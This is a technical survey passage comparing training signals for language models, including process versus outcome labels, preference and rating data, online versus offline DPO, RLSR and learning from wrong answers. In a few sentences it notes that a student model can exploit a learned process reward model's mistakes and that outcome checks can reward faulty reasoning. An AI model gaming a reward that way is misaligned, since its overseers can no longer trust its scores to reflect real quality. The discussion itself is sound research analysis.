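In the large experiment, process labels did better than outcome labels at all five levels of difficulty. If information were the whole explanation, their lead should shrink on easy problems. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, which suggests that it rated some wrong solutions above correct ones. This may be because answer checks accepted bad reasoning during training. The experiment also did not equalise the data or the judge, so its results are weak evidence for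 a separate mechanism.

A comparison at equal information would give the outcome model more solutions, about seven for each process-labelled one if a tenth of solutions are correct. Nobody ran exactly that test here, but Lightman and colleagues observe that a small amount of process supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision lead to similar performance. They use this to reconcile their result with Uesato and colleagues'. One would also expect similar performance if process labels were mainly a more concentrated form of the same information.

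### When outcome labels are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that outcome labels can sometimes do nearly as well as process labels. They consider a fixed dataset of $n$ sequences with $H$ steps each. Every step earns a reward that the learner never sees, and the outcome label is the sum of these rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner chooses the step-reward function $\hat r$ whose totals best match the labels, then trains as if $\hat r$ were the true step reward.

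Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing steps, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the average that the fitted rewards predict. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given state with how often the dataset does, and takes the largest such ratio. If the data cover every state and action that matters, outcome labels therefore cost at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

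This is surprising because $\hat r$ could overrate step 3, underrate step 7 and still match every total. But if many sequences pass through the same state and then continue differently, these errors can't cancel in all of them, so $\hat r$ must be nearly right both before and after that state. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

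Two of their conditions fit language models badly. The first is coverage. When the state is the whole text so far, two solutions that differ in the first line never share a state again, so the errors can cancel. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of the ten steps in a solution, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce the whole solution. The last state contains the whole solution, so $C$ is at least 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that token-level coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole sequences.

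The second condition is that the outcome is a sum. In the experiment by Lightman and colleagues, it was a product, because the judge accepted a solution only if every step passed. Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that with such an all-or-nothing outcome, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ sequences, even with good coverage.

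Suppose, for example, that a task consists of ten choices between two options, and that coin flips produced the data. Each right option appears in half of the sequences, so $C$ is only 2, but just one sequence in 1,024 gets all ten choices right. Nearly every outcome label is therefore "wrong", which doesn't show which choices were bad. If the label were instead the number of right choices, simple regression would soon identify the right options. Marks on all ten steps would reveal every right option from a single sequence. Marks that stop at the first error lose much of this advantage on random data, because only one sequence in 512 gets the first nine choices right and so receives a mark on the tenth.

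A generator that often solves the problem is far from this worst case. Ren and Xie also work out how much more data a learner needs without step labels when the outcome is a sum of step rewards. The learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sequences to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a factor of $H$ more than with a reward at every step.

Learning from outcome labels can be hard even when the task is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. It shows that they can learn efficiently from outcomes under a coverage condition, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which the reward has $d$ parameters and learning from outcome labels alone takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$. With step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough. In another example, the algorithm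 alone causes the failure. A learner that first fits a reward model to outcomes and then uses it to explore can get stuck where it gathers no useful data, whereas the paper's method, which fits rewards and values together, succeeds with the same kind of label. Poor results from outcome labels can therefore come either from information the labels lack or from an algorithm that uses them badly.

### Process labels made from outcomes

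If process labels help mainly through their form, labels that a computer derives from outcomes should help too. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, makes such labels without anyone marking steps by hand, by having a model finish a partial solution several times and recording how often it reaches the right answer.

Jia and colleagues describe two ways to turn these success rates into rewards. A step's Q-value is the success rate after it, and its advantage is the change in success rate that the step causes. If the student that gets 17 × 4 right on a quarter of its tries makes no other mistakes, its success rate is 25 per cent at the start and still 25 per cent after "17 × 20 = 340". The rate then rises to 100 per cent after "17 × 4 = 68" or falls to zero after "17 × 4 = 58". The advantages are therefore 0 for the first product, +0.75 for 68 and −0.25 for 58.

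Over a whole solution, the advantages add up to the outcome minus the initial success rate:

$$\sum_h A_h = R - V_0.$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $V_0$ is 0.25. Rewarding advantages therefore favours the same solutions as rewarding outcomes, but it assigns credit to the steps responsible. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantages of any policy leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. Rewarding Q-values can lead to a worse policy, because Q-values count the same prospect of success again at every step, so a policy can score well by staying in promising positions.

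Process labels derived from sampled continuations need no new human information, but they require more checks against the answer key. With eight continuations from each of ten steps, labelling one solution takes 80 more checks. These could provide up to 80 bits of information, far more than a person provides by marking the first error. If derived labels beat ordinary outcome training, the extra checks could be the reason. A fair baseline would therefore let the outcome-trained model make 80 more checked attempts for each solution labelled.

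Implicit process rewards avoid these continuations. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes them as the result of training a reward model on outcomes and using the log probabilities it induces as a reward throughout the response. For example, the DPO score $s(y)$ is a sum with one term for each token, so a model that learns to give right solutions a high total also assigns a value to every token. By the data-processing inequality, these values contain no information beyond what is in the outcome labels and the pretrained model, so any advantage over the outcome labels must come from the mechanism or from information already in the pretrained model.

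Uesato and colleagues have evidence that the pretrained model's knowledge matters. Their outcome reward model predicted after every step whether the final answer would be right. These predictions agreed with human process labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77 per cent, probably because recognising a correct step is easier than working out the final answer in advance. Presumably the model could already do school arithmetic, and outcome training brought out an ability to check it. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

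The form of the signal also mattered in their reinforcement learning. They trained a model that was given human solutions only as five examples in its prompt. When training kept solutions with the right answer, 16.6 per cent of the model's final answers were wrong, and 12.4 per cent of its correct answers had faulty reasoning. When training instead kept the solutions that the outcome reward model scored highest, those figures fell to 13.8 and 5.5 per cent. Both methods depended on the same answer key, so the difference is hard to attribute to new task information.

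The estimates of faulty reasoning are rough, however, ranging from 2.1 to 22.8 per cent for the first method and from 2.6 to 8.4 for the second, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake. In a further comparison, human step labels brought no additional benefit. For systems that started from the model that had imitated human solutions, final-answer error was 12.9 per cent with the process reward model and 12.7 with the outcome reward model.

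### Process rewards in reinforcement learning

A reward model that picks good solutions from a fixed set may still be a poor training signal, because the student can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off in GRPO between a reliable answer check, which is sparse but hard to exploit, and a learned process reward, which is denser but can be biased, badly calibrated or exploited by the student.

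One solution is to give outcomes priority over process scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process reward models can favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method, PROGRS, therefore uses process scores only to compare solutions within two groups, right solutions and wrong ones. In principle, this gives GRPO a training signal even when all of a student's attempts fail, because some failures still rank above others. PROGRS consistently improved first-attempt accuracy over outcome-only training on five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and AIME.

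Process rewards evidently still helped in 2026, but this result can't isolate the effect of their form, because the process reward model is a second judge, trained separately. Its rewards may contain information about good reasoning that an answer check doesn't provide. A stricter test would take both rewards from one judge, as the small experiment by Lightman and colleagues did, and then train students on them.

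In robotics, a robot can't return at will to an earlier position and try again many times, so estimating a success rate from each step is impractical. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* proposes another functional form for the process reward and reports that it outperforms the forms common in language-model work. If these rewards all come from the same record of successes and failures, differences between them reflect how well each form guides learning.

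### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

Studies of reward models had long not settled whether ratings or preferences work better, partly because the available datasets contained only one or the other. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same pairs of responses. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice.

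The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must prefer the better of two responses. The second column counts the possible values of one annotator's labels for a pair of responses, so it is only an upper bound.

| Label for each pair | Ceiling (bits) | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 1.0 | 91.5 |
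| Which is better and by how much, used as a margin | 2.6 | 91.5 |
| Which is better and by how much, used as a weight | 2.6 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness rating of each response | 4.6 | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 7.2 | 93.7 |

Ratings beat plain preferences by 1.5 points but beat preferences with strengths by only 0.3, which is within the noise for a test of this size. So most of the apparent advantage of ratings came from the degree of difference, which plain preferences do not record. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method accounts for all the information in the labels.

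The two rows with a ceiling of 2.6 bits show what happens when the method doesn't. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the better response minus that of the worse one, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. The two losses are

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

The margin loss pushes the rewards of the two responses further apart when the preference is strong. The weighted loss treats a strong preference like several copies of the same pair. Both losses used the same labels, but only the weighted loss improved on training with preferences without strengths. Testing only the margin loss could have led to the conclusion that strengths contain nothing useful.

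The combined model's score suggests that the two forms also complement each other. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Further training the rating model on weighted preferences raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7, while training it on plain preferences lowered the score to 92.7.

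The written reasons contained the most information of any label but gave the worst results. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write an annotator's justification and then name the better response, and another only to name the better response. The first scored 88.1 and the second 90.0. The judges, responses and general method were the same, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels with more information train better models. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, too, imitating written reasons did worse than learning from labels alone.

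However, the model had to write its reasons before reaching a verdict, and a mistake in them could lead to the wrong verdict. The training set was also small, with about 6,800 pairs. Using three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, so the text had some value. Perhaps the model needed many more examples to separate the reasons from the annotators' wording.

### Several kinds of feedback, one source

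Turning richer feedback into preferences removes much of the difference between forms. In *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 give three kinds of feedback on answers from a small chat model, Vicuna-7B. GPT-3.5 suggested improvements, which Vicuna then carried out, rewrote answers itself, and chose between Vicuna's answer and one from a larger model. All three kinds of feedback became pairs of a better and a worse answer, which were used to train a reward model for RLHF.

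On 300 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the resulting students average scores of 3.77 for critiques, 3.80 for rewrites and 3.82 for preferences, on a scale from 1 to 5. Vicuna had scored 3.49 before training. Such close scores would be expected if the reward model learned much the same from all three kinds of pair. It was never given the text of a critique, only the resulting answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about critiques as a direct training signal. It does suggest that whether Vicuna or GPT-3.5 wrote the better answer mattered little when the answer was used only for comparison.

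Yu and colleagues mixed three forms of label, using critiques for the problems they classed as easy, rewrites for medium ones and preferences for hard ones. Nearly all of the gain over preferences alone came from summaries, where the score rose from 3.29 to 4.10. Question answering improved by 0.03 and dialogue did not improve, so the benefit of mixing may be specific to summarization.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* generates six kinds of feedback by computer for ten simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or driving on a motorway, with 10,000 items of each kind. Ratings and comparisons come directly from the true reward function, while demonstrations and corrections come from expert policies. The other two kinds describe groups of similar situations and actions, by giving a group's average reward or by stating which of two groups is better. For each kind, the paper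 trains a reward model and then an agent on that model's rewards.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The two descriptive kinds generally did best, though demonstrations beat them on a swimming task. These results challenge the common assumption that comparisons are the best choice, but the same number of items provided different amounts of information depending on the kind of feedback. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry 3.3 bits, while a comparison of two segments can carry about one. A description gives the average reward of a group of single steps, so it resembles a process label that covers many cases at once.

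The sources of feedback weren't quite equal either, because the experts who gave the demonstrations had already learned from the true reward function. Each demonstration therefore contains the results of long practice, whereas a rating evaluates a single segment of 50 steps. Reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than the others did. Yet on a simulated humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones, particularly rewards learned from demonstrations. Feedback can evidently teach good behaviour without conveying the reward function accurately, so a reward model's accuracy in recovering the true reward is a poor measure of how useful the feedback was.

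As noise in the feedback increased, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. A ranking of label types obtained with a perfect judge may therefore not hold for human judges. Combining the label types by averaging all six reward models matched the best single type on one running task but did no better than the average type on a walking task.

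*MAVRL* (2026) combines types in a more principled way, by treating every kind of feedback as evidence about one unknown reward function $r$. With $D_i$ for the feedback of type $i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid D_1,\dots,D_k) \propto p(r)\prod_i p(D_i \mid r).$$

Each factor is the likelihood of that feedback if $r$ were the true reward. On this view, two kinds of feedback are equally informative when they narrow down the possible rewards equally, whatever their form. The paper reports that learning from several types together recovers the reward better and makes the resulting policies more robust. A comparison would also have to hold the total amount of feedback constant to attribute such a gain to variety.

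In theory, too, comparisons need not be worse than numerical outcome labels. Ren and Xie show that preferences between whole sequences give the same leading dependence on sequence length and coverage as numerical totals, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. Their proof assumes that the probability of preferring one sequence depends smoothly on the difference in reward, so many noisy choices together reveal how large the difference is. If a judge always picked the better response, however small the difference, the choices would not show how much better it was.

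### Equal time is not equal information

For anyone who pays annotators, the practical comparison is between labels that take the same time to produce. None of the experiments above gave people equal time for each form. The closest is an argument by Lightman and colleagues that, without an answer key, an outcome label and a label for the first error take about the same time, because a person can call a solution wrong only after finding a mistake, and by then knows where it is.

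Suppose that checking a ten-step solution takes five minutes and that a tenth of solutions are correct. An annotator who records only the outcome provides 0.47 bits, while one who also records the position of the first error provides about 3.5 bits. The process label therefore has seven times as much information for the same annotation time, so better results with process labels would be no evidence of a better mechanism.

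The result reverses if the judge has an answer key. If comparing a final answer with the key takes five seconds, the judge can check 60 solutions in five minutes and provide about 28 bits, eight times as much as the single process label. Outcome labels could then do better because of the amount of information alone, even though they don't show where any of the errors are.

What annotators can see matters as much as how long they work. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Uesato and colleagues let theirs see a full solution. A solution speeds up the work and lets people mark steps in problems they couldn't solve themselves, so an hour of their labels can provide knowledge that an hour of unaided labelling would not.

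## The same data under different training methods

Experiments that fix the dataset and vary only the training method come closest to isolating the effect of the feedback mechanism. The best-known example compares online RLHF, in which a reward model scores new responses from the student, with offline DPO, which uses only the labelled pairs. Online training tends to produce better students, even though the reward model adds no information beyond the labels.

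The proof by Swamy and colleagues that both routes lead to the same student under ideal conditions rests on a simple relation between rewards and probabilities. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards the student for high scores $r$ and for variety in its responses. The best possible student $\pi_r$ then satisfies

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{\pi_r(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_r \mid x)} = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

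The constant $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The student's probabilities therefore predict the preference labels exactly as well as the reward model does. If no reward model fits the labels better, no student does either, and training directly on the labels would have produced the same student.

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on a fixed set of human preferences, using Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline student trained directly on the human preference pairs. For online training, a reward model learned from the same pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoint as the student. The student wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both methods used DPO with the same settings and number of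 gradient steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online student's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline student's at every fraction of the preference data tested.

A round of online training also improved a student already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass over the original pairs did.

### Explanations that fell short

One common explanation is that a student benefits especially from practising on its own responses. Swamy and colleagues object that a reward model trained on the old pairs labels those responses, so the labels contain no new human judgement. Another explanation is that DPO keeps the student close to the reference model less effectively. But both methods used the same constraint here, and adding a stronger constraint to DPO in earlier studies closed only part of the gap.

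Online training might also pose an easier optimisation problem. Redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts that nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed.

Reward models may also handle varied data better than students do, and the human preferences covered summaries from many models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved a student already trained with offline DPO, but online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO.

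They call that tie unsurprising, because online training was then just relabelling the same kind of summaries. But the tie also suggests that much of the original 10-to-12-point gap came from a mismatch between the student's summaries and those in the human data. Training on the student's own responses may therefore matter more than the paper's argument about information implies, even if it isn't the whole explanation.

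The last of these explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model trained on the same pairs. A model that gave one score to a whole response predicted held-out preferences best. One that added up token probabilities did worse, and one that also compared them with those of a reference model, as DPO does, did worst. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Better generalisation describes the advantage but doesn't explain why one network should judge better than another trained on the same examples.

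### Easier to check than to write

Swamy and colleagues favour a generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing one. For example, checking that 17 × 24 makes 408 takes one multiplication, but finding two factors of 408 takes a search. In their own example, a maze, a few successful and failed routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas learning the best move directly requires examples at every junction.

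They assume that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. The preference data may then be enough to identify a good reward model but not a good student. With that reward model, reinforcement learning needs to search only among students that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible students. DPO has to search the full set with the same data. Its token probabilities also define a reward, but they must encode, at every point, which next word leads to a good summary, so learning them is as hard as learning to write.

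Judging these summaries apparently did not need a large model. A reward model much smaller than the student picked summaries almost as well as one the student's size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish when the task is so short that writing takes no planning, or when the reward is as complicated as the ideal student. Swamy and colleagues tested the first case with two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, and online training raised the win rate by only about 1 point over offline DPO. For the second case, they used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. Scoring with ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, although the student still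 had room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

Both predictions came true, but the results could have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for one student to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the human summary when scoring a new one, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Both tests also started online training from the offline DPO student, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10-to-12-point gap, which came from training that started from the SFT model.

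The advantage should also disappear with unlimited preference data, because enough examples would identify the best student directly. But it had not begun to shrink with the largest dataset tested. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarisation probably needs far more data than they had, so this prediction remains untested.

### Demonstrations as targets or as a reward

A demonstration can also serve as a standard for judging the student's own attempts. In RLSR, short for reinforcement learning with supervised reward, the student writes eight responses to each prompt and earns more reward for those closer in meaning to the demonstration. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, measures this closeness. For a response $y$ and a demonstration $y^*$, the reward is the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

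$$r = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}.$$

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared this reward with SFT on the same 100,000 demonstrations from each of two datasets, TULU and INFINITY. Both methods started from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length. The small embedding model has 33 million parameters and the large one has 8 billion.

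| Student and data | Untrained | SFT | RLSR, small embedder | RLSR, large embedder | SFT, then RLSR (small) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TULU | 0.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 7B, TULU | 9.0 | 8.3 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 32B, TULU | 6.0 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama 8B, INFINITY | 0.2 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen 7B, INFINITY | 9.0 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 30.7 |
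| Qwen 32B, INFINITY | 6.0 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 45.3 |

RLSR beat SFT in four of the six cases with the small embedding model and in five with the large one. Applying RLSR after SFT, using the same demonstrations, added 5.3 to 9.8 points in every case (last column). The models had evidently not learned everything useful from the demonstrations through imitation, although some of the gain may come simply from more training.

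The length adjustment matters to these results. RLSR students wrote shorter responses on TULU. Without the adjustment, the 32-billion-parameter RLSR student with the small embedding model had a win rate of 10.3 per cent, slightly below the 10.9 per cent for SFT.

RLSR also scored higher than SFT on most of 18 standard tests, but largely because SFT lowered the model's scores. When Llama was trained on TULU, RLSR with the small embedding model scored higher than SFT on 11 tests and tied on one. On eight of those 11, SFT left Llama with a lower score than it had before training, and on four of those eight, RLSR also lowered the score, but by less. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the untrained model scored 65.4, SFT 57.0 and RLSR 65.0. The two methods ran on different software, and the learning rate for SFT was ten to thirty times as high as for RLSR, so SFT might have lowered scores less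 with a lower learning rate.

Imitation was clearly better than RLSR at teaching Llama to obey explicit instructions. IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as a set length or format. SFT on TULU raised Llama's score from 18.0 to 58.4, while RLSR raised it only to 20.6. Two responses can mean nearly the same thing even if only one follows the requested format, so similarity in meaning is a poor measure of this skill.

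Reinforcement learning can also recover accuracy lost during SFT. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game in which the player must make 24 from the values of four cards, then tested them with changed values for the face cards. Llama's accuracy on the changed game peaked at 17.5 per cent early in SFT and fell to 9.0 by the end. Reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4. The study applied the two methods in sequence and did not compare them on equal data, but it supports the view that some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage comes from undoing or avoiding damage.

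### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer likely

RLSR needs an outside model to judge similarity. The student's own probabilities can do the job instead when the data contain a reference answer. In Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, the student writes a chain of thought $z$, and the reward is the log probability it then assigns to the reference answer $a^*$. For a prompt $x$, the training gradient is the average over chains of thought of

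$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x,z).$$

The left term reinforces chains of thought after which the reference answer is likely. The right term is ordinary SFT on the answer, with the chain of thought as context.

The students were 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, already tuned to follow instructions. They trained on about 7,000 problems from MATH or about 39,000 from DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage they solved when they always chose the most likely next token.

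| Student and data | Untrained | SFT on the answer | Likelihood reward | Right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 17.1 | 14.4 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 21.2 | 18.3 | 56.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 9.9 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 11.5 | 37.9 | 38.3 |

With the same reference answers, the likelihood reward beat SFT by 22 to 39 points. But the SFT student had to answer without any chain of thought, so the gap mostly measures the value of reasoning before answering. A fairer control would train the student to imitate its own successful reasoning.

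The two reward columns are easier to compare because both students reasoned and both rewards came from the same answers. The scores were close in three of the four cases, so how an answer was turned into a reward made little difference in those cases. It mattered more when the students sampled their answers at random instead of choosing the most likely token. The likelihood-trained students then scored 7 to 13 points lower than those trained on right-or-wrong rewards, probably because the likelihood reward encourages a student to spread probability over several plausible answers.

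The advantage over SFT disappeared on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the reference text a higher probability. The likelihood reward and SFT gave the same perplexity to two decimal places in all four combinations of student and dataset.

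The chains of thought had also almost vanished. On proofs, Llama's shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. With no reasoning left to reinforce, only the SFT term of the gradient remained. The untrained models tended to predict the reference answer better after short chains of thought, so training rewarded shorter ones. Penalties that prevented the collapse made performance worse. SFT directly minimises perplexity, so a tie on this measure doesn't show that the two methods would produce equally good proofs.

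### What wrong answers contribute

Reinforcement learning uses a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on the failures helps. In both studies, a model repeatedly attempted mathematics problems and an automatic checker marked its answers. The simplest method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate the correct attempts and discards the rest.

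Wrong answers can teach a student what the right ones look like. Let $p$ be the student's success rate on a problem, $\pi^+$ the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^-$ that of its wrong ones. Then

$$p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^- = \pi_{\text{old}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the student before the update. If a student answers 408 a quarter of the time and 398 otherwise, removing the wrong answers from this mixture leaves a student that always answers 408. NFT, short for negative-aware fine-tuning, uses this identity to train on wrong answers with an ordinary supervised loss. With unlimited data and model capacity, the wrong answers alone would lead to the same student as the correct ones.

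Chen and colleagues also prove that NFT and GRPO make identical updates when the student trains only on fresh responses and both methods give hard problems the same weight. Calling NFT supervised learning and GRPO reinforcement learning therefore explains little about their results.

In their experiments, every method used the same problems, software and general settings. Xiong and colleagues instead tuned each method separately on the same set of problems. The "correct only" column for their students shows results from RAFT++, an improved version of rejection fine-tuning that limits how far the student can move in each update. The last column gives the share of the total improvement that came from training on correct attempts alone.

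| Study and student | Untrained | Correct only | Correct and wrong | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 (NFT) | 83% |
| Chen, Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 (NFT) | 78% |
| Xiong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 56.1 | 56.3 (GRPO) | 99% |
| Xiong, Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 27.6 | 28.4 (GRPO) | 95% |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't need wrong answers. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 59.9 with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, which was slightly better than with NFT. Training it only on correct attempts achieved 77 per cent of DAPO's gain. The larger gap for this student suggests that failures may matter more as models grow, though two model sizes with different pretraining are weak evidence of a trend.

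Optimisation details can matter more than learning from wrong answers. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, plain rejection fine-tuning scored 52.3 on Qwen. The limits in RAFT++ added 3.8 points, while RAFT++ and GRPO differed by only 0.2. Reinforce, an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning that also penalises wrong answers, scored only 53.9.

When every attempt at a problem fails, Reinforce's penalties can do harm because they push the model away from all of those attempts without showing it a better one. GRPO makes no update in this case. In a separate test on Llama, removing such problems produced most of GRPO's improvement over Reinforce. A reader comparing the two methods could easily credit GRPO's formula for a gain that came mostly from leaving out unhelpful data.

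Wrong answers seem to help mainly by keeping the student's attempts varied. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its responses soon became more alike, and its progress slowed after about 100 rounds. Xiong and colleagues then loosened the limit on how much a token's probability could rise. This kept the responses more varied and improved the later results, even though the student still trained only on correct answers. Chen and colleagues likewise found that responses became less varied under rejection fine-tuning and more varied under NFT. If variety is what matters, wrong answers are useful less for the information they provide about the task than for keeping the student exploring.

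### Learning from the difference between weak responses

Offline preference data also contain a kind of negative example, the rejected response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which even the better response generally came from a weaker model than the student. SFT on the better responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. For a 3B Llama model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it to 59.0.

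DPO beat SFT by 8.4 points on the larger student, but 7.8 of those points came from SFT making the student worse. The remaining 0.6-point improvement is still surprising, because the student was already better than the responses it learned from. Geng and colleagues propose that the student learns from the difference between the two responses in each pair, and can continue in that direction beyond the better one.

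In a simple experiment, a model that normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response was trained on examples with two or three.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three | 6.1 |

The control with equal numbers of headings shows that DPO alone did not cause the increase. But the student eventually turned almost every word into a heading, so the preference pushed it toward more headings without setting a limit. A demonstration with three headings does set a limit, even if it is a bad one for this student.

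The effect was much smaller for general ability. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own responses to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model, its average score rose by 0.4 points. Reversing the preferences lowered the score by 0.7 points, and SFT on its own responses lowered it by 1.2. The 8B model could already write every preferred response, so the small gain can't come from better demonstrations. The training might have elicited ability it already had, or it might have learned from the weaker model's mistakes.

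Geng and colleagues also tested the idea against the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Tülu 3 learned preferences from responses by much larger models, which GPT-4o judged. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of responses from two small Qwen models, and assumed that the 3-billion-parameter model's response was always better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. A model trained on these pairs from the same SFT checkpoint matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 tests. Strong teachers and a strong judge therefore seem to have added little at this stage, although the checkpoint had already been through SFT.

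This is a weaker control than the one in Swamy and colleagues' study, because SFT and DPO used different parts of the same dataset. SFT never saw the rejected responses, and the preference label matters only if a method can compare the chosen response with the rejected one. DPO's advantage over SFT on these pairs therefore reflects both a different mechanism and additional information.

### When equal data means equal information

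Online methods also create data during training, and whether this adds information depends on what scores the new responses. In Swamy and colleagues' main experiment, the new scores added no outside judgement, but online training used extra computation to write and score 25 summaries per prompt, which matching the number of gradient steps doesn't account for. RLSR's embedding models may have added outside information because they were pretrained separately, though the small one is unlikely to contain much information about the tasks.

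An automatic checker with an answer key is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems for roughly 5,000 steps with batches of 512. If each item in a batch was one marked response, the checker supplied about 2.6 million marks, or 150 per problem. The marks for one problem could carry up to 150 bits, but an answer between 0 and 999 takes only about ten bits to specify. Any further information in the marks is about which of the student's own attempts reach that answer, and the student can learn this only by making those attempts.

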